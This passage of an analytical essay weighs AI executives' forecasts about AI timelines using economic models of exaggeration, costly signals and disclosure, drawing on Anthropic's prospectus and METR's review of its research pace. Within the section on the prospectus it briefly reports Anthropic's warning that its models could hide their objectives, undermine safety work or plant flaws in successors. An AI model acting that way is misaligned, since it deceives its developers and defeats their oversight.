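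Altman made a softer claim about agents, writing that the first of them "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, lists this as a miss. But Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Fortune, 2026). At least one agent had arguably joined the workforce by then, though one engineer's habits don't show a material change in what companies produce.

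### Ninety percent of which code?

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

In October 2025, about seven months later, he insisted that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim using public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees. Its estimates, together with figures from elsewhere, give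 different verdicts depending on the code one counts:

- **Some teams at Anthropic:** true, though only for a minority of them.
- **All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that somebody runs once:** possibly close to 90%, but hard to measure.
- **Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase:** more like 50%.
- **Code everywhere:** well short. In a survey by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

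Redwood Research called it charitable to read Amodei's forecast as applying only to Anthropic. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that this reading was charitable, arguing that AI's share of code should be highest at companies that write routine software. The Information took Amodei to mean all code.

Later figures were closer to his forecast but did not settle the argument. Cherny said in January 2026 that AI's share of code across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower figure, putting Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. The Decoder reported the same figure under a headline that said over 90%. At Google, AI's share of new code was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

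So Amodei was too early, but he was right that the change would be fast. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits. Anyone who expected it to stay below 20% for another two years would have been much further off. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) similarly judged that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his main fault was oversimplifying.

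Redwood Research tried to measure the error. It read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, and thought nine to fifteen months more realistic. Its own forecast would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did, an advantage of a little over one bit. That is modest evidence about whose judgement is better. Redwood worried more about Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss, and concluded that listeners should trust precise figures in Anthropic's formal publications over his remarks in interviews. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" supports that advice.

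The share of code that AI writes is also a weak measure of how close AI is to doing an engineer's job, which is what listeners want to know. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei could have been exactly right about the percentage and still have given listeners a misleading impression.

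### A goal that OpenAI graded itself

OpenAI is the only company in the table with a successful forecast to report, and it judged that success itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had one.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also noted that the definition's qualifiers matter a lot, since the system only has to handle clearly specified tasks of a few days' work, with a human steering. eWeek added that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

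The announcement is still some evidence of success. Suppose OpenAI would have declared success 95% of the time if the system deserved the name, and 60% of the time if it fell somewhat short. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6. It would be much higher if OpenAI had published a test in October 2025 and let someone else run it.

Unlike a weather forecaster, a company can also work to make its target come true. OpenAI could put more staff and computing power into building the intern, or choose a goal it was already close to reaching. Meeting the intern target on time shows that OpenAI can plan about a year ahead. That is relevant to its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, but that goal is further off and depends on problems nobody has yet solved.

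### Who picks the claims?

Public scorecards offer a quicker answer, but their success rates depend on which forecasts they track. By 4 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted one as correct, a success rate of 20%. It is meant to track the "loudest" predictions, which are not a fair sample because they tend to be bold, and bold claims fail more often than cautious ones.

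Suppose an executive makes twenty dated claims and is right about ten. If a critic notices eight of the failures but only two of the successes, the published record shows 20% accuracy. A press office with the opposite habit would report 80% for the same person. John Gruber of Daring Fireball admits to this kind of selection, saying he put Amodei's forecast in his calendar because he expected to laugh at it a year later. He changed his mind in this case, but people rarely make a note to revisit forecasts that sound reasonable.

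Deadlines also affect which claims get graded. A forecast of "within two years" can be graded long before one of "within ten", so the graded forecasts on a new scorecard are mostly those with the shortest timelines. The Ledger still lists as pending LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away and an older forecast by Hassabis of five to ten years.

Graders may also test something the speaker didn't say. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marks this as a miss because radiologists did not become obsolete, and cites a rise in their number in the United States from 30,723 to 36,024. That rise shows his career advice was bad, but not whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is what he forecast.

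### Forecasters with less to sell

The Ledger's only success came from a researcher, not an executive. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard that July with 35 points out of 42. But Yudkowsky had only given this a probability of at least 16% when he and Paul Christiano recorded their disagreement in early 2022. Christiano gave it 8%.

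Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. The result is therefore about one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, close to the amount Redwood Research claimed against Amodei. The evidence favored the person who expected faster progress in the first case and the person who expected slower progress in the second.

Other forecasters with no AI company to promote were less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists gave the Olympiad gold an average probability of 8.6%. The superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, gave it 2.3%. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters predicted about 13% for June 2022, and the actual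 score was 50%.

These results show that forecasters with nothing to sell can still be wrong. A listener who discounted every executive and relied on neutral forecasters would have been badly unprepared for what AI did in mathematics. But the results don't show that executives forecast better. The two groups answered different questions, and executives rarely publish probabilities that anyone could score against those of neutral forecasters. The Olympiad question is also famous partly because the answer surprised people, so choosing it makes those who expected fast progress look better, just as choosing Musk's 2024 claim makes the sceptics look better.

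The superforecasters' error is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter with track records. They were well calibrated on the hundreds of questions that earned them their name, which were mostly about politics and economics. That calibration did not carry over to AI, where they also underestimated progress on the tournament's other benchmarks.

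## Costs of exaggerating and actions that back a claim

AI executives' forecasting records are too short to prove much, but a penalty for exaggerating can restrain even a speaker with no record. Economists call it a *lying cost* if it grows with the size of the exaggeration. The penalty can be legal, reputational or psychological.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Every message has a literal meaning, such as "AGI will arrive in 2029", and the penalty grows the further that meaning is from what the speaker knows. Auditors may catch and punish a false report, faking a report takes work, and many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them. In the model, nearly every speaker still exaggerates, and listeners correct for it.

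### Three years too early, and nobody fooled

Suppose an executive names a date x years earlier than the one he privately expects. Each year by which he makes the milestone seem nearer is worth g to him. The exaggeration costs him kx², where k measures how severe the penalty is. Listeners have learned to add e years to any date they hear, so his payoff is

g(x − e) − kx²

One more year of exaggeration always brings him g, but it costs more the further he has already gone (2kx at the margin). He stops where the two are equal:

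x = g/(2k)

The executive exaggerates by the same amount however many years, e, listeners add to his date. Listeners who know g and k can therefore set e to g/(2k) and recover the date he really expects.

If g = 6 and k = 1, the executive exaggerates by three years. The third year adds 6 to his benefit and 5 to his cost, but a fourth would add 7 to his cost for the same benefit. The rising cost of each extra year stops the escalation seen with cheap talk, where an executive who knew that listeners were adding two years had a reason to take four off his forecast.

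Suppose an executive expects the milestone in 2032. If he announces 2029, listeners add three years and believe 2032, so the exaggeration gains him nothing and costs him 9. If he announces 2032, listeners still add three years and believe 2035, which costs him 6 × 3 = 18. Honesty costs him twice as much as exaggerating because listeners already assume he exaggerates by three years.

Listeners will therefore be too skeptical of an executive who doesn't exaggerate. If Hassabis did say AGI was two to three years away and meant it, an audience used to executives understating their timelines by three years would conclude that he expects it in five or six.

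The correction also goes wrong when executives exaggerate by different amounts and listeners can't tell who exaggerates more. If half of them exaggerate by three years, and the other half, whose lying cost is three times as high, exaggerate by only one, listeners can do no better than add about two years to every date. They then expect the milestone a year later than the executives who exaggerate less do, and a year earlier than those who exaggerate more.

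### When the early dates run out

The calculation assumes that an executive can always name an earlier date. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani had shown in 2007 that when speakers can always exaggerate further, their claims can reveal everything they know, even if lying hurts them only slightly. But a milestone that hasn't happened can't arrive before today. Kartik proved that with such a limit, some information always gets lost, provided that a speaker who expects an earlier date than another never names a later one. To stand out, each speaker has to name an earlier date than those who expect the milestone later. Eventually no earlier date is left, so those who expect the milestone soonest all make the same claim.

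This crowd can be large. Suppose listeners think every date in the next twenty years is equally likely, and g = 6 and k = 1 as before. An executive who expects the milestone in ten years says seven years, and one who expects it in five says two. Executives who expect it near the end of the twenty years exaggerate less, but everyone who expects it within 4.85 years says "now".

That cutoff comes from an executive who is indifferent between two claims. If he expects the milestone in z years, he can exaggerate by the usual three years, at a cost of 9, and listeners will work out the truth. Or he can join the crowd. Listeners who hear "now" know only that the speaker expects it somewhere between now and z years away, so they guess z/2. He gains 6 × z/2 but pays z² for the larger exaggeration. He is indifferent when

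3z − z² = −9

which gives z = 4.85. An executive who expects the milestone within months can't make himself understood, because people who expect it in four years say the same thing. Listeners put both at about 2.4 years. If the lying cost were half as large, the crowd would include everyone who expected the milestone within about nine years.

An executive who claimed that AI could already do everything would invite an immediate test, so the earliest practical claim is probably something like "the end of next year". Musk has used that phrase twice, in 2024 and 2026. If the model fits him, we can learn little from his date except that he is one of the executives making the most extreme claim they can.

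Kartik shows that gullible listeners can also act as a lying cost. If a fraction q of listeners take every claim at face value, the effect on a moderately biased speaker is like a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q). A laboratory head who wants his staff to hurry a little doesn't want the trusting ones to plan for the wrong year, so their trust restrains him. But someone selling shares who wants buyers to believe the earliest possible date has more reason to exaggerate when some buyers are gullible.

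### A podcast and a prospectus

The same executive may exaggerate by different amounts in different places. Suppose that on a podcast g = 6 and k = 1, so he names a date three years too early. Making the milestone seem nearer might be worth twice as much to him (g = 12) in a prospectus, the document a company gives to people who may buy its shares. But if the lying cost is 24 times as high there (k = 24), he exaggerates by only 12 ÷ 48 = 0.25 years, or three months.

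Speakers often use a formal and an informal channel together. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a sales agent who has to send his manager a demand forecast with supporting figures. He can also add a remark that he loses nothing by distorting, such as "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual". If he would lose enough by distorting the formal report, his manager can infer what he knows from it, except at the top of the scale, where agents with different information file the same report and only their remarks can distinguish them. If agents lose almost nothing by distorting it, they all file the highest report, and any information is in the remarks. Executives have much to lose by distorting a date in a prospectus, so such a date would make most podcast forecasts redundant.

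Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. Someone suing over a claim made on a podcast generally has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

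A 1995 law gives listed companies a safe harbour against private lawsuits over many of their forecasts. The law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, which is how Anthropic describes its share sale on the cover of its S-1. Courts may still protect a forecast in an offering if it comes with specific warnings. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can cover Amodei's later forecasts if he includes suitable warnings, so he probably faces less legal risk by naming a date in 2027 than he would have by naming one in the prospectus.

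### What Anthropic told its investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing are warnings, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If they misbehaved, they could undermine this work or introduce flaws into their successors. Anthropic added that it might become worse at measuring whether its models do what it wants, because they have become better at hiding their objectives.

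Anthropic changed what it said about faster research twice in fifteen days, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

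Under the policy, progress has doubled if one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. If such a doubling held, a milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away. But Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

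In the November amendment, Anthropic also limited what investors should expect from self-improving AI. According to Hunt, the company doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible.

Amodei's essays and interviews are more vivid than Anthropic's S-1. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in June he wrote that powerful AI would probably follow if the scaling laws held for another year or two. Mowshowitz found that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. In its essay on self-improving AI, which falls between the two, Anthropic wrote that such AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but dated that stage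 "20XX?" on the essay's timeline.

So the place where exaggeration carries the heaviest penalty contains no date to correct. An executive can avoid the penalties for lying, such as damage to his reputation, by being vague. The November statement is also hard to disprove because it describes what Anthropic expects. A court would probably have to decide whether the company really expected it or had a reasonable basis for saying so.

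Investors who lose money sue over promises that failed or dangers the company didn't mention. They rarely sue over a warning about something that never happened. A company therefore takes little legal risk by warning that AI may soon accelerate research beyond the company's control, and the warning also advertises the product. This makes the risk section of a prospectus a worse guide to timelines than its legal status suggests.

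Some of what Anthropic wrote deserves more weight. Its statement that its models already do a growing share of its research is about the present, and lawyers for disappointed shareholders could check it against internal records. Its admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is embarrassing and unlikely to help sell shares. Both statements support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't help much in choosing between 2028 and 2032.

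### What a doubter could not afford to do

Executives can also back their claims with actions. A *costly signal* is an action that would not be worth taking for someone who did not hold the belief it conveys. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asking why employers pay educated workers more even if their education teaches them nothing useful.

In his example, half the workers produce 1 unit and the rest produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Each year of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker half as much, perhaps because he finds studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else, so studying for y years raises a worker's pay by 1.

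The less productive workers stay away if y is above 1, since studying would cost them more than it gained. The more productive ones study if y/2 is below 1, so y has to be below 2. With y at 1.5, education sorts the workers perfectly. At 0.5 everyone would study, and a diploma would mean nothing. For timelines, the same condition is

cost to a believer < gain from being believed < cost to a doubter

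where a believer expects the milestone soon and a doubter does not. The size of the cost is not enough, because an action that is equally expensive for both can't separate them.

An order for computing power could meet the condition. Suppose a company can place a $10 billion order for 2028 that it can't cancel. The capacity will be worth $15 billion if powerful AI has arrived by then, and $6 billion if it hasn't. A believer who thinks the chance is 80% values the capacity at $13.2 billion and expects a profit. A doubter who thinks it is 10% values the capacity at $6.9 billion and expects to lose $3.1 billion. The order is convincing as long as a reputation for believing in short timelines is worth less than $3.1 billion to the doubter.

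Either of two small changes would stop the order from working as a signal. If ordinary customers would pay $9.5 billion for the capacity even without powerful AI, the doubter values the order at $10.05 billion, so he places it too. If outside investors bear four fifths of any loss, the doubter's own expected loss falls from $3.1 billion to about $0.6 billion, which he might gladly accept to impress the next round of investors.

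### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described four categories of signals that governments and companies can use to show that they mean what they say about AI. The examples in the table apply these categories to timeline claims.

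| Category | How the cost works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The speaker makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break | OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher |
| Sunk costs | The speaker pays at the start and can't get the money back | An employee who gives up shares when leaving |
| Instalment costs | The speaker commits to payments that continue into the future | A contract for computing power that lasts ten years |
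| Reducible costs | The speaker pays at the start but may earn the money back later | A data centre that can also serve ordinary customers |

The categories describe when a cost falls and whether the person or company bearing it can recover it. They don't show whether someone who expects long timelines would have taken the same action, so that has to be checked for each action.

OpenAI's target month ties its hands only weakly. A company that set the same target but privately expected an automated researcher in 2035 would be embarrassed in March 2028, but by then it might have finished selling its shares. It could also reduce the embarrassment by redefining the goal, as OpenAI has already partly done.

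Amodei's call to slow down would have required Anthropic to give up much more if the company had promised to slow down on its own. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling this out.

### Hundreds of billions for computing power

The largest actions behind any timeline claim are contracts for computing power. The totals for Anthropic vary with the date and with what people count. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) put the total at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. A week later, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported $895.4 billion from the amended filing.

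These sums are large for a company with $17 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, but an executive who expected only a few good years of selling coding tools might still have signed the same contracts. Spread over nine years, even the larger total comes to about $99 billion a year. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year and had grown 47% in three months, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. One more quarter of growth at that rate would bring it to about $100 billion a year. However, growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before, and not all of that revenue would be profit.

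The length of these commitments is also weak evidence of short timelines, because capacity that a company pays for until the mid-2030s is useful under almost any timeline in which AI keeps selling. Rijo reports that $5 billion of short-term computing power turned Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. This hurried spending is weak evidence too, because a company with long timelines and impatient customers would also have rented extra capacity.

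Much of the money belongs to other people. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the share sale, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion, so the rest has to come from customers and later investors. If demand disappoints, shareholders and suppliers will bear most of the loss. Google and Amazon own about 14% and nearly 15% of Anthropic, respectively, and also supply its computing power. Because they earn money from those sales, their involvement doesn't independently confirm short timelines.

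The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect enormous demand for AI, but much weaker evidence of when they expect powerful AI to arrive. If a company in Anthropic's position had a 90% chance of signing when it expected powerful AI by 2029, and a 60% chance when it expected it in 2040, signing would favor the earlier expectation by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

### Shares kept and shares sold

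Insiders who keep their shares give up the safety of spreading their investments, and outsiders often take this as a sign of confidence. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company was to sell about 801 million shares and existing holders only 24 million, or 3% of the shares offered.

Insiders usually can't sell freely when a company first lists, so keeping their shares then is not good evidence of confidence. Dina reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Because they couldn't yet sell the other 90%, keeping it didn't show what they believed about AI. Those who sold the full 10% may have done so for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

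Even if Anthropic's shareholders could sell freely, it would be hard to infer their timelines from whether they sold. A shareholder who expects powerful AI in two years and thinks Anthropic will own it should keep every share, but one who expects it just as soon and fears a catastrophe, or thinks money will matter less afterwards, has a reason to sell and spend the money now.

Anthropic's decision to sell new shares casts some doubt on whether its leaders have very short timelines. The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf pointed out in 1984 that managers who believe their shares are worth more than the market price are reluctant to issue new ones. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each. If its leaders thought the true value was $150, the target set by the brokerage Needham, they would have expected every new share to give its buyer $67 at the expense of existing holders. They might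 have accepted this because they needed money for computing power, so the sale is only slight evidence against their having short timelines.

### Bets

A bet seems to be the ideal costly signal, because its expected cost depends on what the bettor believes. In an even bet of $1 million that AI will surpass people at everything digital by the end of 2027, someone who thinks this is 80% likely expects to win $600,000 on average, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely expects to lose $800,000.

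Musk ignored both million-dollar bets that Marcus offered him, one for each "end of next year" prediction. If he had accepted in 2024, he would have lost.

Musk's silence about a critic's offer of a $1 million bet is weak evidence of whether he believes his own forecast, because the stake means so little to him. For someone with $500 billion, it is like 20 cents for a person with $100,000. He could have accepted for the publicity even if he privately doubted the forecast, and he might have ignored the offer to avoid giving a critic attention even if he believed it. If he would have ignored it 95% of the time when he believed the forecast and 99% of the time when he doubted it, his silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, which only slightly lowers the odds that he believes it. His response to a stake he would notice, such as a tenth of his fortune, would be stronger evidence, but nobody has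 the money to take the other side.

The offers may not reveal more about Marcus, even though a million dollars is presumably a lot of money to him, because someone who expects an offer to be ignored risks little by making it.

Marcus did find somebody to bet with at the end of 2024. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until he left a few months earlier, agreed to give $20,000 to charity unless AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. He may have been less sure and accepted the odds partly to get a public test of the question. Still, few executives have risked even this much on a forecast.

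The winner of a bet about powerful AI may also have no use for the money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists at the start of 2030. But doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and many people who expect no catastrophe borrow on worse terms.

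### Resignations

Employees who resign in protest often give up a larger share of their wealth than any executive has given up to support a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which put at risk OpenAI shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them, and he kept them. The signal is just as strong, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

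The refusal shows that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, and almost certainly that he was sincere about the danger. It is less clear evidence of when he expected powerful AI. Suppose that 20% of employees who thought AI was dangerous and near would refuse to sign, along with 10% of those who thought it was dangerous but twenty years away, and 1% of those who weren't worried. An employee who thought AI was dangerous and near would then be 20 times as likely to refuse as one who wasn't worried, but only twice as likely as one who thought it was dangerous but distant.

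Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 cost him his salary and presumably any unvested shares. Within days he was due to appear with Senator Bernie Sanders and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon at an event calling for human control of AI, according to a news item reproduced in Marcus (2026), *President Trump’s Date With Destiny?*. Like Kokotajlo's refusal, the resignation is mainly evidence of sincere fear.

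The timing of Coxon's departure may offer a little more evidence of how soon he expected the danger. He left about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. If he had thought the danger was twenty years away, he could have stayed longer and perhaps left richer, so leaving when he did suggests he thought time was short. But a campaigner with long timelines might have chosen the same moment, because journalists pay most attention to a company when it is about to sell its shares.

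## Evidence that outsiders can check

Bets and resignations can show that somebody believes a claim, but sincere people are often wrong. If a company shows its evidence, listeners can judge the claim itself. Economists use the term *verifiable disclosure* for evidence that a speaker can withhold but can't fake, such as a car's service history stamped by the garage.

### Why silence should count against a company

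In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out how listeners should interpret a speaker who could have shown such evidence but didn't. Suppose an auditor has measured how much AI speeds up a company's research and certified the result as a number between 0 and 1. Investors initially think every value is equally likely. The company wants them to believe the number is as high as possible, and it can either publish the certificate or say nothing.

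If no company published, investors would assume the average, 0.5, for each one. Every company with a higher number would then gain by publishing. Investors would conclude that any silent company was below 0.5 and would assume 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then have a reason to publish too, after which investors would assume 0.125 for those still silent, and so on. This process, called *unravelling*, ends when every company except the worst has published and investors treat silence as a 0.

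The company always wants listeners to hold a higher belief, which makes its cheap talk uninformative. The same motive leads a speaker with a certificate to show it whenever it would raise listeners' belief above what they would otherwise assume.

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also applies to statements that are true but vague. If a company proves only that its number is at least 0.4, investors should assume it is exactly 0.4, because a company with a higher number would have proved that instead.

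Unravelling requires that the evidence exists, that listeners know it exists, that publishing it has no downside for the company, and that listeners know what the company wants them to believe. AI companies keep a great deal to themselves, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for them, and all four are doubtful.

### A good excuse

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the speaker might have no evidence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the auditor never finished, and the company can't prove this. Companies with a certificate publish it if their number is above a cutoff, c, and otherwise stay silent.

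Silence then comes from two groups. Companies without a certificate make up 0.25 of the total and average 0.5. Companies hiding a low number make up 0.75c and average c/2. Investors can't tell them apart, so their estimate after silence is

(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75c × c/2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75c)

A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing c or by saying nothing, so this estimate has to equal c. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

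3c² + 2c − 1 = 0

The positive solution is c = 1/3. Companies with numbers in the bottom third hide them, and investors treat a silent company as if its number were 1/3. Half of the silent companies have nothing to publish, and the other half can hide their low numbers because investors can't tell the two groups apart.

In general, the cutoff is √q ÷ (1 + √q), where q is the chance of having no evidence. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon showed in 1988 that the cutoff falls as evidence becomes more likely to exist, but it falls slowly. When the chance of having no evidence is 5%, the bottom 18% can still hide their evidence, and when it is 1%, the bottom 9% can.

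AI companies usually excuse their silence by saying that publishing would help competitors or be unsafe. Robert Verrecchia found in 1983 that disclosure works in a similar way when it harms the speaker. If publishing harms a company by 0.1 on the same scale, it publishes only when its number is at least 0.1 above what investors would infer from silence. If c is the lowest number it would publish, investors infer an average of c/2 from silence. So c = c/2 + 0.1, which gives c = 0.2, and the bottom fifth of numbers stays hidden.

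All of this assumes that listeners are properly suspicious. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher one. The first player could not lie, so full unravelling was possible.

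Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was hidden, and the players hiding numbers had predicted this fairly accurately. For example, if players hide only 1s and 2s, and hide both equally often, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a guess of 2 rewards them for hiding. Guessers became more sceptical when they were repeatedly told the number after guessing, but people reading AI companies' announcements hardly ever find out what was left out.

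### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave rare access to an outside group, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mainly to analyse the data.

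METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
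| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, a pace of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

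METR sees two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made.

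Even so, this is much better evidence than an executive's word. METR has no shares to sell, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its staff had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's access to unreleased models also made a difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain.

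### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

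Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help any rival, and readers who worry about a race between laboratories might not want Anthropic to publish it. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, which makes it an excuse in Dye's sense.

It also complicates the rule that silence is bad news, because the most impressive evidence may be the most dangerous to publish. Suppose a company is equally likely to be improving its models at 1, 2 or 2.8 times the old pace, and wants investors to think it is fast. At 2.8 it never publishes, because the evidence would show rivals how to catch up. At 1 it doesn't publish because the evidence would show that it is slow. Investors who hear nothing should therefore estimate 1.9, the average of 1 and 2.8. A company at 2 publishes, because investors would otherwise estimate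 its pace at 1.9. Investors can infer that a silent company is either much slower or much faster than one that publishes, but they can't tell which.

METR's position avoids part of this problem because it had seen the missing evidence and could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It also had a right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. But the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and METR admits that this is more trust than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so another evaluator could have read it differently.

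The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a bigger loss for anyone interested in dates, because whether a doubled pace will continue, rise further or fall back depends on those bottlenecks. Readers have only a summary of that analysis.

### A report that erred on the slow side

In one important case, METR found more acceleration in the private data than Anthropic had announced. It should have found less if the company exaggerated its progress whenever it could.

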